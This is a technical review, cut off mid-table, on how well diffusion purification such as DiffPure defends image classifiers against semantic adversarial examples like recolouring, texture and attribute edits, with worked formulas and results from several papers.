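# Diffusion purification against semantic adversarial examples: evidence, adaptive attacks and cost

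## What is a semantic adversarial example, and how does diffusion purification work?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can often alter a picture so that the network mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The two main defenses are adversarial training and adversarial purification. In adversarial training, engineers train the classifier on attacked images. In adversarial purification, they leave the classifier unchanged and first pass every incoming image through a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) to try to remove the attacker's changes.

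Diffusion purification is adversarial purification with a diffusion model, a generative model that makes images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reference method, DiffPure. DiffPure adds a measured amount of random noise to the image, removes the noise with the diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier. Nie and colleagues had faint perturbations in mind, which they describe as small local structures added to the data. An attacker who repaints a wall or dyes someone's hair makes a different kind of change, which a method that removes faint perturbations may not remove.

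### Small perturbations and semantic changes

Write F for the classifier, x for the clean image and δ for the change. The usual attacker, as Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, formulate the problem, looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, and L0 counts the pixels that differ. An Lp-bounded attack sets a budget in one of these norms, usually written ε, and searches only for changes within it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, a common L∞ budget is 8/255, so no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. The search mostly relies on gradients. The Basic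 Iterative Method, for example, computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel value, moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the error, clips any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats until the classifier's label changes.

Hosseini and Poovendran drop the norm and put human vision, which they write as Ω, in its place:

find x′ such that Ω(x′) = Ω(x) and F(x′) ≠ F(x)

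A semantic adversarial example may change an image by any amount, as long as a person still recognises the same object. Their simple attack converts the image to hue, saturation and brightness, then adds one random number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, leaving brightness unchanged. It tries this up to 1,000 times. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, an older but widely used network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift was enough for more than 14% of the images. Adversarial training against small perturbations gave little protection against these colour changes, as the accuracy of a network trained this way fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

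A uniform hue shift can turn a face green, which people notice. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) therefore recolours each region separately. A segmentation network splits the picture into regions, and the attack treats people, sky, vegetation and water as sensitive because odd colours are easy to notice there. The attack works in the Lab colour space, which has one channel for lightness and two for colour (a, from green to red, and b, from blue to yellow). It leaves lightness unchanged everywhere and doesn't recolour people. Sky, water and vegetation receive random shifts within a range that looks natural for them, while other regions, such as walls and curtains, may take any colour. The shifts start mild and grow with the number of tries, and the attack stops once the classifier's label changes. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces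 the random shifts with a library of colour distributions from real photographs, 20 for each of 150 kinds of region. It selects the combination that most misleads a model the attacker has, then refines the colour mapping by gradient.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of a texture change, in which a classifier labelled an altered photograph of a beacon as a nautilus, a shelled sea animal. Bhattad and colleagues first find the photograph of the target class nearest to the victim image in a network's feature space. They summarise its texture as correlations between features in adjacent layers of a pretrained network, then adjust the victim's pixels until its correlations approach those. A much more lightly weighted term in the objective pushes the classifier towards the target label. Using the nearest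 photograph gives cleaner pictures than using a random one, which leaves visible artefacts. The attack made ResNet-50, another standard network, give the chosen wrong label for 97.99% of images. Bhattad and colleagues also built a recolouring attack. In one of its cruder outputs, the road was changed from grey to blue and the classifier labelled a plainly visible car as a tench, a fish. They found that the colours an unconstrained attack picks are often common in photographs of the target class, which may help explain why such changes work.

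The attribute edit is the most elaborate of the three. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, start from a portrait and an editing network that redraws it with one attribute changed, say blonde hair instead of black. They then blend the internal features of the original and the edited version, location by location, and optimise the blending weights until a face-verification system accepts the result as a different, chosen person. A smoothness term keeps neighbouring weights alike so that the face does not break up. They did this for 17 attributes, mostly facial expression and hair colour, and report 67.7% success on a real-world verification platform to which the attack had sent no queries. Their main target is face verification, not object classification, so their numbers do not translate directly to the benchmarks on which purifiers usually compete. (Shamsabadi and colleagues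 use the name SemanticAdv for Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shift, which is an unrelated method.)

Researchers disagree about whether any of these images look unmodified. Bhattad and colleagues ran user studies and judged their images photorealistic, while Shamsabadi and colleagues relied on an automatic quality score. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested three colour attacks and three diffusion-based attacks with 346 participants and found that none produced images that looked unmodified. They also give the strictest definition so far of what they call an unrestricted adversarial example. Human annotators must give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier must misclassify it after classifying the original correctly, and the average human rating of how modified it looks must stay within a small tolerance Δ of the rating for real images. Many published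 semantic attacks would fail the last condition. For studying purifiers, the condition on human labels is the one that matters, because a recoloured car that looks a little odd is still a car, and a defended classifier should recognise it.

StAdv, a spatial attack that recurs in the DiffPure literature, fits neither group. It moves pixels along a smooth flow field, which bends the picture slightly instead of adding noise or changing its colours.

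### What the attacker knows, and how researchers count success

Attackers differ in their access to the classifier. They can run the Basic Iterative Method directly if they have the classifier's weights and gradients. ColorFool works by trial and error, so it needs only the output labels. Attackers with no access can try a transfer attack, in which they attack a model of their own and hope that the result also misleads the target. Semantic changes tend to transfer better than faint noise. Shamsabadi and colleagues made ColorFool images against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes. These images changed the label of ResNet-50 itself in 91.7% of cases, of the smaller ResNet-18 in 34.8% and of the older AlexNet in 59.2%. The figures for the Basic Iterative Method were 87.3%, 12.3% and 8.7%.

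An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defense and optimises it against the whole defended system, including the purifier. An attack computed against the classifier alone and then sent to the purified system is a transfer attack, even if the attacker knows every weight of the classifier. The recolourings, texture changes and face edits described above are therefore transfer attacks if someone feeds them to DiffPure unchanged. Accuracy can be much higher under transfer attacks than under adaptive ones. When Nie and colleagues took L∞ attacks that had reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to 0% accuracy and passed them through DiffPure, accuracy rose to 89.58%. Under their adaptive attack it was 70.64%, and later tests found a lower figure.

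Two common measures are robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images that the system still classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share that it misclassifies. Papers disagree on how attack success rate should treat images that the model misclassified before the attack. Hosseini and Poovendran count such an image as an adversarial example with zero perturbation, while Fazlija and colleagues exclude it. Shamsabadi and colleagues compare the model's label after the attack with its label before, whether or not the earlier label was correct.

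Counting images that the network already misclassified can substantially change an attack's reported success rate. Yuan and colleagues report that adversarial images made using ResNet-18 misled a different network, Inception-v3, in 48.3% of cases, but Inception-v3 also misclassified 19.2% of the unaltered images. If all of those errors persisted under attack, the attack succeeded on about 36% of the images that Inception-v3 had originally classified correctly. Robust accuracy has a similar problem, because it also falls when purification alone causes an image to be misclassified. Measuring it also takes a lot of computation. Nie and colleagues used a fixed sample of 512 test images, so each image changes the result by about 0.2 percentage points.

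### DiffPure step by step

A diffusion model comes with a clock t that runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, practically pure noise. DiffPure uses the "variance-preserving" version, which follows the stochastic differential equation

dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw

where w is a random walk. The first term shrinks the image towards uniform grey and the second adds fresh Gaussian noise, with β(t) setting the pace of both. In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), the source of this equation, β rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20. *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method that noises and denoises in much the same way as DiffPure, uses the same two values for all three families of models from which DiffPure takes its denoisers.

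The noising needs no simulation, because the equation has a closed solution. Given the attacked image x_a and a chosen noise level t*, DiffPure jumps straight to

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel value, and α(t) is e raised to minus the integral of β from 0 to t. That integral, which *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) writes out, equals ½ (β_max − β_min) t² + β_min t.

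Take t* = 0.1. The integral is ½ · 19.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.1095, so α is about 0.896. DiffPure therefore multiplies the image by √0.896, or 0.947, and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.104, or 0.32. These models represent pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, by the convention of *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), so 0.32 corresponds to about 41 steps on the familiar scale from 0 to 255. An L∞ perturbation of 8 steps shrinks to 7.6 and lies under noise whose typical size is more than five times as large. Other noise levels follow from the same formula:

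| Noise level t* | α(t*) | Image multiplied by | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.939 | 0.969 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.947 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 0.788 | 0.887 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.396 | 0.630 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.281 | 0.96 |

Then comes the denoising. DiffPure starts from x(t*) and solves the reverse equation with the clock running back from t* to 0:

dx̂ = −½ β(t) [x̂ + 2 s(x̂, t)] dt + √β(t) dw̄

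The trained network s estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images at level t. The score gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises its probability fastest. Since dt is negative, each step scales the pixel values up slightly (undoing the earlier shrinkage), moves the image along the score, and adds a little new noise. Nie and colleagues use steps of 0.001, so at t* = 0.1 the solver takes 100 steps, each with one pass through the network. Making the steps ten times smaller barely changed their robust accuracy.

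The reverse equation does not include the attacked image x_a, so the output depends on x_a only through x(t*). The network fills in the rest from what it learned from clean photographs. Nie and colleagues tested a variant, based on a different sampling scheme, with a term that pulls the result towards the input, but the best setting in their search made that pull very weak. The output is also random, since each run draws different noise, so two runs on the same image produce slightly different pictures.

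Finally, the purified image goes to an ordinary classifier, which is not retrained and receives no information that the image was purified. The diffusion model is also off-the-shelf. Because neither network was trained on attacks, Nie and colleagues claim that the method needs no assumption about the form an attack will take.

### Two theorems and the choice of noise level

Nie and colleagues support the design with two results. One concerns whole populations of images. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. Their distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a quantity that is zero only when two distributions coincide), never grows:

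∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. The proof also yields the speed of the approach. The divergence falls at a rate of ½ β(t) times the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions, so more noise per unit of time, or a sharper local difference between the two populations, makes them merge faster. Nie and colleagues conclude that for any small tolerance some t* exists at which the two are that close. From there on both go through the same denoising, and no common processing step can increase the divergence between them again, so the purified images end up at least as close as the noised ones were.

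This is a reason to add noise, but it doesn't determine how much to add. The t* needed to bring the divergence below a given tolerance depends on how far apart the populations were initially, which nobody can measure from a single image.

The other result is about one image. Write x for the clean image, ε_a for the perturbation, x̂(0) for the purified output and γ(t*) for half the integral of β up to t*. If the network's score estimate never exceeds ½C_s in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ (δ now being a small probability of failure)

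‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s

where C_δ depends only on δ and on the number of pixel values. In words, the purified image lies no further from the clean one than the size of the perturbation, plus an allowance for the random noise, plus an allowance for the network's corrections. Both allowances grow with t*.

Nie and colleagues take this bound as a reason to avoid large t*, and it supports little more than that. Its right-hand side is smallest at t* = 0, where the output is just the attacked image, so the bound alone never favours purification. It is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, t* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the noise term is about 27.5, while an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 3.5 on the same scale. The bound also includes ‖ε_a‖ in full, so it guarantees even less for a recoloured image, where ‖ε_a‖ can be much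 larger.

Together the theorems describe a trade-off in how much noise to add. If there is too little, the perturbation survives the noising step and the denoiser may preserve it. Too much noise also hides the features that identify the subject, such as a cat, and the denoiser may return a clean, realistic image of something else. Nie and colleagues found both effects when they varied t* on CIFAR-10. As t* rose, accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily, for example from 91.03% at 0.075 to 89.02% at 0.1, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

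The best setting differed by attack. They report 0.075 for L∞ (budget 8/255), 0.1 for L2 (budget 0.5) and 0.15 for StAdv, but the first two values are probably swapped. Their main CIFAR-10 comparisons use 0.1 against L∞ and 0.075 against L2. They also explain that stronger perturbations need more noise and that the L2 attack perturbs the image least, which fits only if the values are swapped. StAdv needs the most noise either way.

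The right amount of noise also depends on the images. Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.15 on ImageNet, and to 0.4 and 0.5 on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to detect a single attribute such as eyeglasses. At 0.5, an image keeps little more than a quarter of its original contrast, under noise of standard deviation 0.96. Even so, the eyeglasses classifier was right on 93.77% of unattacked portraits, presumably because glasses cover many pixels and the noise averages out across them. A defender has to fix t* before knowing which attack will be used. When Nie and colleagues tested a single setting against L∞, L2 and StAdv together, they chose 0.125, a compromise among attacks that either add faint noise or bend the image slightly. None of these attacks recolours the image, and in their conclusion they say the method cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

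## Why can colour, texture and attribute changes survive purification?

Nie and colleagues attribute the colour limitation to diffusion models' sensitivity to image colours. Their term, colour "corruptions", usually means accidental damage such as fading or fog, and they don't explain whether purification would preserve a deliberate recolouring or distort it further. A worked example in their appendix, included for a different purpose, suggests that even a large change survives when photographs naturally vary widely in the same respect.

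### An image made of one number

Nie and colleagues wanted to check that their attack computed gradients correctly, so they built a case simple enough to solve by hand. The image is a single number, and its clean values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and variance s. The usual noising turns an attacked value x_a into x(t*), and α is short for α(t*) from here on. Since every distribution here is Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives the exact output of a perfect denoiser. That output is random, and its average is

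[(1 − α) μ + s √α · x(t*)] / (1 − α + α s)

This is a compromise between the typical value and the noisy input. It lies close to μ when clean values rarely stray from μ (small s), and it follows the input when they vary widely (large s). If an attacker moves the clean value by δ, the average output moves by δ multiplied by

α s / (1 − α + α s)

Nie and colleagues give only the gradient of the denoising step. Multiplying it by the √α from the noising step gives the share of the change that survives. This share does not depend on δ, so a shift of 80 steps shrinks by the same proportion as a shift of 8.

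A picture is a sum of many patterns, from a flat tint across the whole frame down to the finest checkerboard. If the patterns form an orthonormal basis (all of unit length and mutually perpendicular), the added noise has the same variance in each of them. Natural variation, however, differs greatly between patterns. For one colour channel of a 32-by-32 image, the strength of the flat pattern is 32 times the average pixel value. If this average varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.31 on the scale from −1 to 1, or about 40 steps out of 255, the variance s is roughly 100. On a 256-by-256 image, the same spread gives about 6,400. Fine detail varies far less, and 0.01 is a reasonable stand-in for its variance.

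| Noise level t* | Fine detail (s = 0.01) | Mid-scale pattern (s = 1) | Overall brightness, 32×32 (s = 100) | Overall brightness, 256×256 (s = 6,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.15 | 3.6% | 79% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 40% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 8% | 90% | 99.8% |

These shares are calculated from a simplified model and have not been measured on a trained purifier. The pattern arises because DiffPure draws its noise independently for every pixel, so the noise largely cancels in any average over many pixels. In this model, at t* = 0.1, the average brightness of a purified CIFAR-10 image typically lands within about 2 steps of the attacker's chosen average. Colour balance varies less between photographs than brightness does, but even with s = 10 the surviving share at t* = 0.1 is 98.9%.

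The smooth part of a small perturbation also survives purification, but the perturbation budget keeps it too small to do much harm. For example, brightening a whole picture by 8 intensity levels has little effect on most classifiers. A semantic attacker has no such budget, so the smooth changes can be larger.

The theorem guarantees that noising brings clean and attacked images closer together, but the same arithmetic shows that the effect can be small. If an attacker shifts every image by the same amount along one pattern, the fraction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that remains after noising equals the surviving share. For a flat tint on CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the divergence falls by only about 0.1%.

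Real diffusion models can preserve either more or less of a change than the example predicts, because photographs aren't Gaussian and their patterns depend on one another. A trained network can detect the outline of a car in a noisy image and redraw it sharply, so the crisp border of a recoloured car can survive where the formula would blur it. The network also learns which colours go with which objects, which could help it undo the attacker's colour change. SDEdit, an image-editing method similar to DiffPure, offers some practical support for the formula. Its users paint rough coloured strokes, and noising and denoising turn these into a realistic picture that largely keeps the colours.

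### The distance bound under large changes

The distance bound includes the attacker's full change, so it becomes much looser when that change is large. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image on a scale from 0 to 1 brightens it by about 25 of 255 levels, and the change has an L2 norm of 0.1 · √3072, or about 5.5. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74.

The proof shows why the bound includes the attacker's whole change. Nie and colleagues split the reverse process into a part that rescales the image and adds noise, and a part that contains the network's corrections. The rescaling exactly cancels the earlier shrinkage, so the change returns at full size. Only the network's corrections could remove it, but the proof uses their maximum size, not their direction. The theorem would hold even if the network pushed every image the wrong way, so it is consistent with purification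 either removing a recolouring completely or leaving it intact.

### Smooth colour changes and the frequency evidence

Most recolourings are smooth within each object, so much of the change lies in broad patterns. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary Lp-bounded attacks to 512 ImageNet photographs, using several networks and budgets. They compared the images before and after with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different fineness, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Unlike most recolourings, these attacks tended to damage both amplitude and phase more at higher frequencies, where the waves are finer.

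Part of that result comes from the measure. Pei and colleagues express the amplitude damage as a percentage of the original amplitude, and fine waves are weak in natural images, so an equal absolute change counts for more there. But relative strength is also what matters to a purifier. They define a signal-to-noise ratio for each wave at each noise level,

√α · |x₀| / (√(1 − α) · |ε|)

where |x₀| is the wave's amplitude in the image and |ε| its amplitude in the noise. The noise is equally strong at all frequencies on average, so the ratio is highest for broad waves. In the Gaussian example the squared ratio is αs / (1 − α), and dividing that by one plus itself gives the surviving share.

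Pei and colleagues argue that DiffPure needlessly damages an image's low frequencies, which the attacker has hardly changed. At every step, their method, FreqPure, copies the amplitudes of the lowest frequencies from the received image into the denoiser's current estimate and keeps the corresponding phases within a narrow range of the received image's phases. This helps against faint noise but would hurt against recolouring. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 71.68% to 77.35% under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

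The frequencies that FreqPure copies include zero, which represents the average of each colour channel. It follows from this design that if an attacker has tinted the picture, FreqPure restores the tint at every step. Pei and colleagues tested only Lp-bounded attacks, so there is no measurement of how much a tint would reduce accuracy.

*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) offers partial counterevidence. It reports results for purification at t* = 0.15 on ImageNet against attacks that alter the amplitudes or phases of an image's spectrum instead of its pixels. The amplitude attack cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.69% to 12.96%, and purification raised it to 67.06%. Figures for the phase attack were almost the same. Accuracy on purified clean images was about 70%, so purification undid most of the damage. However, the comparison appears to use the same attacked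 images with and without the purifier, which would make these transfer attacks. An attack on the spectrum may also change any frequency, and the formula predicts that changes will survive purification only where they fall mainly on low frequencies.

### Textures and attributes

A texture contains patterns of many sizes, so the formula predicts that some parts of a texture change will survive better than others. At t* = 0.15, a mid-scale pattern with s = 1 keeps 79% of its change and the finest grain keeps less than 4%. The denoiser then adds new grain that fits what is still visible. Bhattad and colleagues, for example, made a classifier label a beacon as a nautilus. The denoiser may fill in masonry and weaken this attack if the beacon's outline dominates, or draw a cleaner shell if coarse shell-like banding does. The Gaussian example can't be used to predict which will happen, because it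 treats every pattern separately. Texture changes probably lose more in purification than recolourings do, but the classifier's output is hard to predict.

Attribute edits pose a different problem because the edited image may look ordinary. If an edit changes a person's dark hair to blonde, the result looks like any other portrait of a blonde person. The score points towards more probable images, but blonde hair isn't improbable, and the purifier doesn't have access to the original portrait.

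In portrait experiments by Nie and colleagues, a classifier correctly judged whether the person was smiling in 89.78% of unattacked portraits after purification at t* = 0.4, and in 87.62% at t* = 0.5. A purifier that preserves real smiles under that much noise will probably also preserve a convincing synthetic one.

Even so, the attack can fail while the visible change survives. The face edits of Qiu and colleagues depend on optimised blending weights as well as on the new hair colour, and the blending may leave faint traces that affect the verification system. Purification could erase those traces and leave the hair blonde. ColorFool stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its images may lie just past the classifier's decision boundary, and the purifier's random redrawing of fine detail could move some of them back across it. The formula predicts only what happens to the colour, so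 an experiment is needed to find out what happens to the label.

### Would a purifier correct an implausible colour?

One could object that a diffusion model has learned what photographs look like, so it ought to treat a blue banana as unlikely and steer it back towards yellow. The worked numbers above leave this out because they use the variance of colour across all photographs. Colour varies much less once the rest of the picture shows a banana, and the formula should use this smaller variance.

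A 16-by-16 patch covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. Purification at t* = 0.1 can undo half of a shift in the patch's average value in one colour channel only if the rest of the image predicts that average to within a standard deviation of about 3 steps out of 255. For a 128-by-128 patch at t* = 0.15, the standard deviation must be half a step. The colour of bananas, for example, varies far more than that with ripeness and lighting alone.

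A bell curve may understate the objection where a colour almost never occurs, but Bayes' rule still applies. Suppose the attacker has shifted the 16-by-16 patch by 25 steps. At t* = 0.1, the noisy pixels are still about 10¹⁹ times more likely under the altered colour than under the original, so a perfect denoiser would restore the original only if its prior favoured that colour by an even larger factor. Trained networks may have priors that strong for some objects. At t* = 0.5 the ratio is less than 2, and a mild prior preference for the original is enough to outweigh it. For a 128-by-128 patch, however, the ratio at t* = 0.5 is about 10¹². The objection is therefore strongest for small images under heavy noise, whereas Nie and colleagues use light noise on CIFAR-10 and much larger images elsewhere.

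Attackers can also avoid the pull by choosing plausible colours, as ColorFool does for sky and vegetation and Natural Color Fool does throughout.

Pulling an image towards realistic images also doesn't always lead to the right class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *NADD* with a distribution that has two peaks, at 1 and −1. After noising, a value that starts at the first peak can follow the reverse process to the second. They call this purification error and note that the convergence theorem doesn't rule it out. An image recoloured with the typical colours of the target class, as in Bhattad and colleagues' unconstrained attack, may start closer to the wrong peak.

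### Would more noise help?

More noise weakens a tint, but it destroys almost everything else in the image first. For removing half of a brightness shift from a 32-by-32 image, the formula gives a t* of about 0.68. At that level the image keeps a tenth of its contrast and only 1% of a mid-scale pattern survives, so the denoiser would have to generate most of the picture itself.

Accuracy falls well before the noise is strong enough to remove an overall tint. Pei and colleagues ran DiffPure on ImageNet at three noise levels, against an L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy rose from 40.63% at t* = 0.2 to 48.24% at 0.3, then fell to 41.67% at 0.4. Clean accuracy fell from 73.96% to 72.85% and then to 61.71%. By the formula, the tint on a 256-by-256 image would still keep 99.9% of its strength at t* = 0.4.

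Nguyen and colleagues try to use far more noise without losing the image's subject. Their method, Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense (NADD), adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 to CIFAR-10 images, equivalent to a t* of about 0.74 in DiffPure. An ordinary diffusion model cannot recover an image from so much noise. In their ImageNet examples, a panda's bamboo stick begins to blur at a noise level of 4, and the panda is unrecognisable at 16. NADD therefore combines each reverse step with a pull towards the received image plus a random offset of length 0.75 to 1.0. The pull is meant to preserve the class, and the offset to keep the result from returning to the attacker's perturbation. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the pull stops when the noise level has fallen to 0.585, and the diffusion model completes the remaining steps without it.

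NADD was tested against three attacks, all with L∞ or L2 budgets: projected gradient descent (repeated gradient steps within a budget) with gradients averaged over random runs, AutoAttack, and a method that replaces the purifier's gradient with an approximation. On ImageNet, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.23%, compared with 42.15% for the best earlier purifier in the comparison. None of the tests involved a change of colour, texture or attribute.

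The design gives little reason to expect an improvement against recolouring. At a noise level of 16, the formula leaves only 28% of a brightness shift on a CIFAR-10 image, so the noise alone would greatly weaken a tint. But the correction pulls towards the received image, which contains the attacker's colours. A uniform shift of 0.1 is more than five times as long as the largest offset, and the offset points in a random direction, so it cancels almost none of the shift. The correction therefore restores the tint that the noise weakened.

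The same mechanism affected faint perturbations in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. When they left the correction on until the end, the model rebuilt the perturbation, so robust accuracy fell close to zero. If the correction stops at 0.585, the network can still denoise enough to remove fine detail, but by the formula more than 99% of an overall tint passes through that last stage.

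## What happens when ready-made semantic attacks are passed through a purifier?

The simplest way to test whether a semantic attack survives purification is to purify images that already fool a classifier and classify them again. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with DiffPure on seven attacks and nine ImageNet classifiers. DiffPure undid most of the damage from faint noise, but for images recoloured with Natural Color Fool, the classifiers' average error rate rose from 35.0% to 58.2% after purification.

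All seven are transfer attacks. An attacker who knows about the purifier can still send a ready-made image, so a purifier that fails against them has a real weakness. But if a ready-made attack fails, a version optimised through the purifier may still succeed, so accuracy in these tests is only an upper limit on robustness.

### Seven attacks through DiffPure

Collins and colleagues used ResNet-50's gradients to compute every attack, then tested the images on ResNet-50 and eight other networks. Two of the eight had been adversarially trained, and four were transformers.

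Five of the attacks edit a real photograph. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack add faint noise, and Natural Color Fool changes the colours. DiffAttack, by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, alters a diffusion model's internal representation of the photograph but keeps the result close to the original. (Kang and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated attack on purifiers.) ACA, by Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues, is less constrained and can change the picture's content.

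The other two attacks generate a new image from scratch. Adversarial classifier guidance, the technique behind AdvDiff, steers a diffusion model with the gradient of the classifier under attack. NatADiff also steers the model towards a text prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, so that the image picks up features of the wrong class. Each attack has one version that targets a random wrong class and another that targets the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to that of the true class.

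The table gives the share of images misclassified. The figures for the other eight networks are averages calculated from the individual results.

| Attack | ResNet-50, unpurified | ResNet-50, purified | Other eight, unpurified | Other eight, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 5.3% | not reported | 5.7% | not reported |
| PGD | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 22.4% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 23.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
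| Natural Color Fool | 74.8% | 68.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |
| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | 92.5% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| Classifier guidance, random class | 99.6% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| Classifier guidance, similar class | 99.9% | 42.4% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 71.3% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

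ResNet-50 has its own column because its results can differ from the average over all nine networks. Purification raised ACA's average success rate from 52.9% to 57.3% but lowered its rate on ResNet-50 from 78.8% to 60.8%. An attack computed on one network usually contains some detail that fools only that network. Purification seems to erase much of this detail, since after DiffPure, ACA and DiffAttack succeed only slightly more often on ResNet-50 than on the other networks.

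Collins and colleagues also tried a defense that needs much less computation, in which the classifier averages its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of the image. It was weak against AutoAttack, which fooled ResNet-50 on 79.4% of images. It did better than DiffPure against Natural Color Fool, where ResNet-50 misclassified 60.2% of images and the other eight classifiers misclassified an average of 31.2%.

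Collins and colleagues don't state the noise level t*, so readers can't compare their result with the trade-off that Nie and colleagues measured. They generated 2,000 images for each NatADiff run but don't say how many images they used for the attacks on photographs. Those photographs come from a standard set that, according to Yuan and colleagues, contains 1,000 images. None of the seven attacks targets a single attribute such as hair colour, so the results are weak evidence about the face edits of Qiu and colleagues. The experiment also omits ColorFool and ReColorAdv, an older attack that maps all pixels of one colour to the same new colour.

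### Errors that the purifier causes

The most serious gap is that the table has no result for unattacked photographs after purification, so errors caused by purification alone count as successful attacks.

The PGD results indirectly show how purification affects images without an attack. PGD images made on ResNet-50 hardly affect the other eight networks, which misclassify 7.3% of them, compared with 5.7% of the original photographs. After purification, the eight networks misclassify 22.4% of the PGD images. On ResNet-152, for example, the error rate rises from 5.2% to 20.3%. Very little of the error after purification can come from the attack, so the eight networks would probably misclassify about a fifth of the original photographs if those were purified.

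With this baseline it is possible to estimate how often an attack fools a classifier on images it would otherwise have got right. If E is the error rate under attack and C the error rate without one, both measured with the same defense, the corrected success rate is

(E − C) / (1 − C)

The formula assumes that every image misclassified without an attack is also misclassified under attack. If some of them aren't, the true rate is higher. The PGD baseline may also be slightly too high, because a few of its errors come from the attack, which would also make the corrected rate after purification too low.

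For the eight networks, Natural Color Fool's corrected rate rises from 26% without DiffPure to 44% with it. ACA's goes from 47% to 44%, so its apparent gain comes entirely from errors that the purifier causes even without an attack. DiffAttack's falls from 38% to 23%. On ResNet-50, purification weakens all three attacks, but Natural Color Fool's corrected rate is still about 60%, down from 73%.

DiffPure therefore gives partial protection against DiffAttack and practically none against ACA, except on the network for which the attacker made the images. Recolouring is the only attack that does more damage in combination with purification than their separate effects would predict. If the two acted independently, the eight networks would misclassify about 42% of the recoloured, purified images, but they misclassified 56.9%. The effect is clearest for ViT-H, the largest network tested. Recolouring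 alone raised its error rate only from 10.9% to 17.2%, but after purification it misclassified 46.1% of the recoloured images, compared with 21.3% of the PGD images.

Another measurement suggests DiffPure was unusually destructive in this experiment. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, purifying ordinary ImageNet photographs at t* = 0.15 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than 7 percentage points, while the PGD results here imply a loss of up to 17 points. Collins and colleagues may have used more noise. ResNet-50 also classifies nearly all of their photographs correctly before purification, so it has more correct answers to lose.

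### Why purification can make a recolouring more effective

Collins and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that recolouring makes an image improbable under the diffusion model, so the denoiser is more likely to fail. The attack takes its colours from real photographs, which weakens this explanation a little, although a colour that is natural for a wall can still be odd for the rest of the scene.

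Older experiments point to a simpler cause. Yuan and colleagues sent colour attacks through several defenses that process the image before classification, and three of these raised the success rate of Natural Color Fool. The first was JPEG compression. The second was ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the image, and the third was NRP, a network trained to clean off adversarial perturbations. Yuan and colleagues made the attacks on Inception-v3 and used VGG-19 as the classifier behind each defense. Unlike Collins and colleagues, they also report how often each defended system misclassified unaltered images:

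| Defense in front of VGG-19 | Unaltered images | ReColorAdv | ColorFool | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
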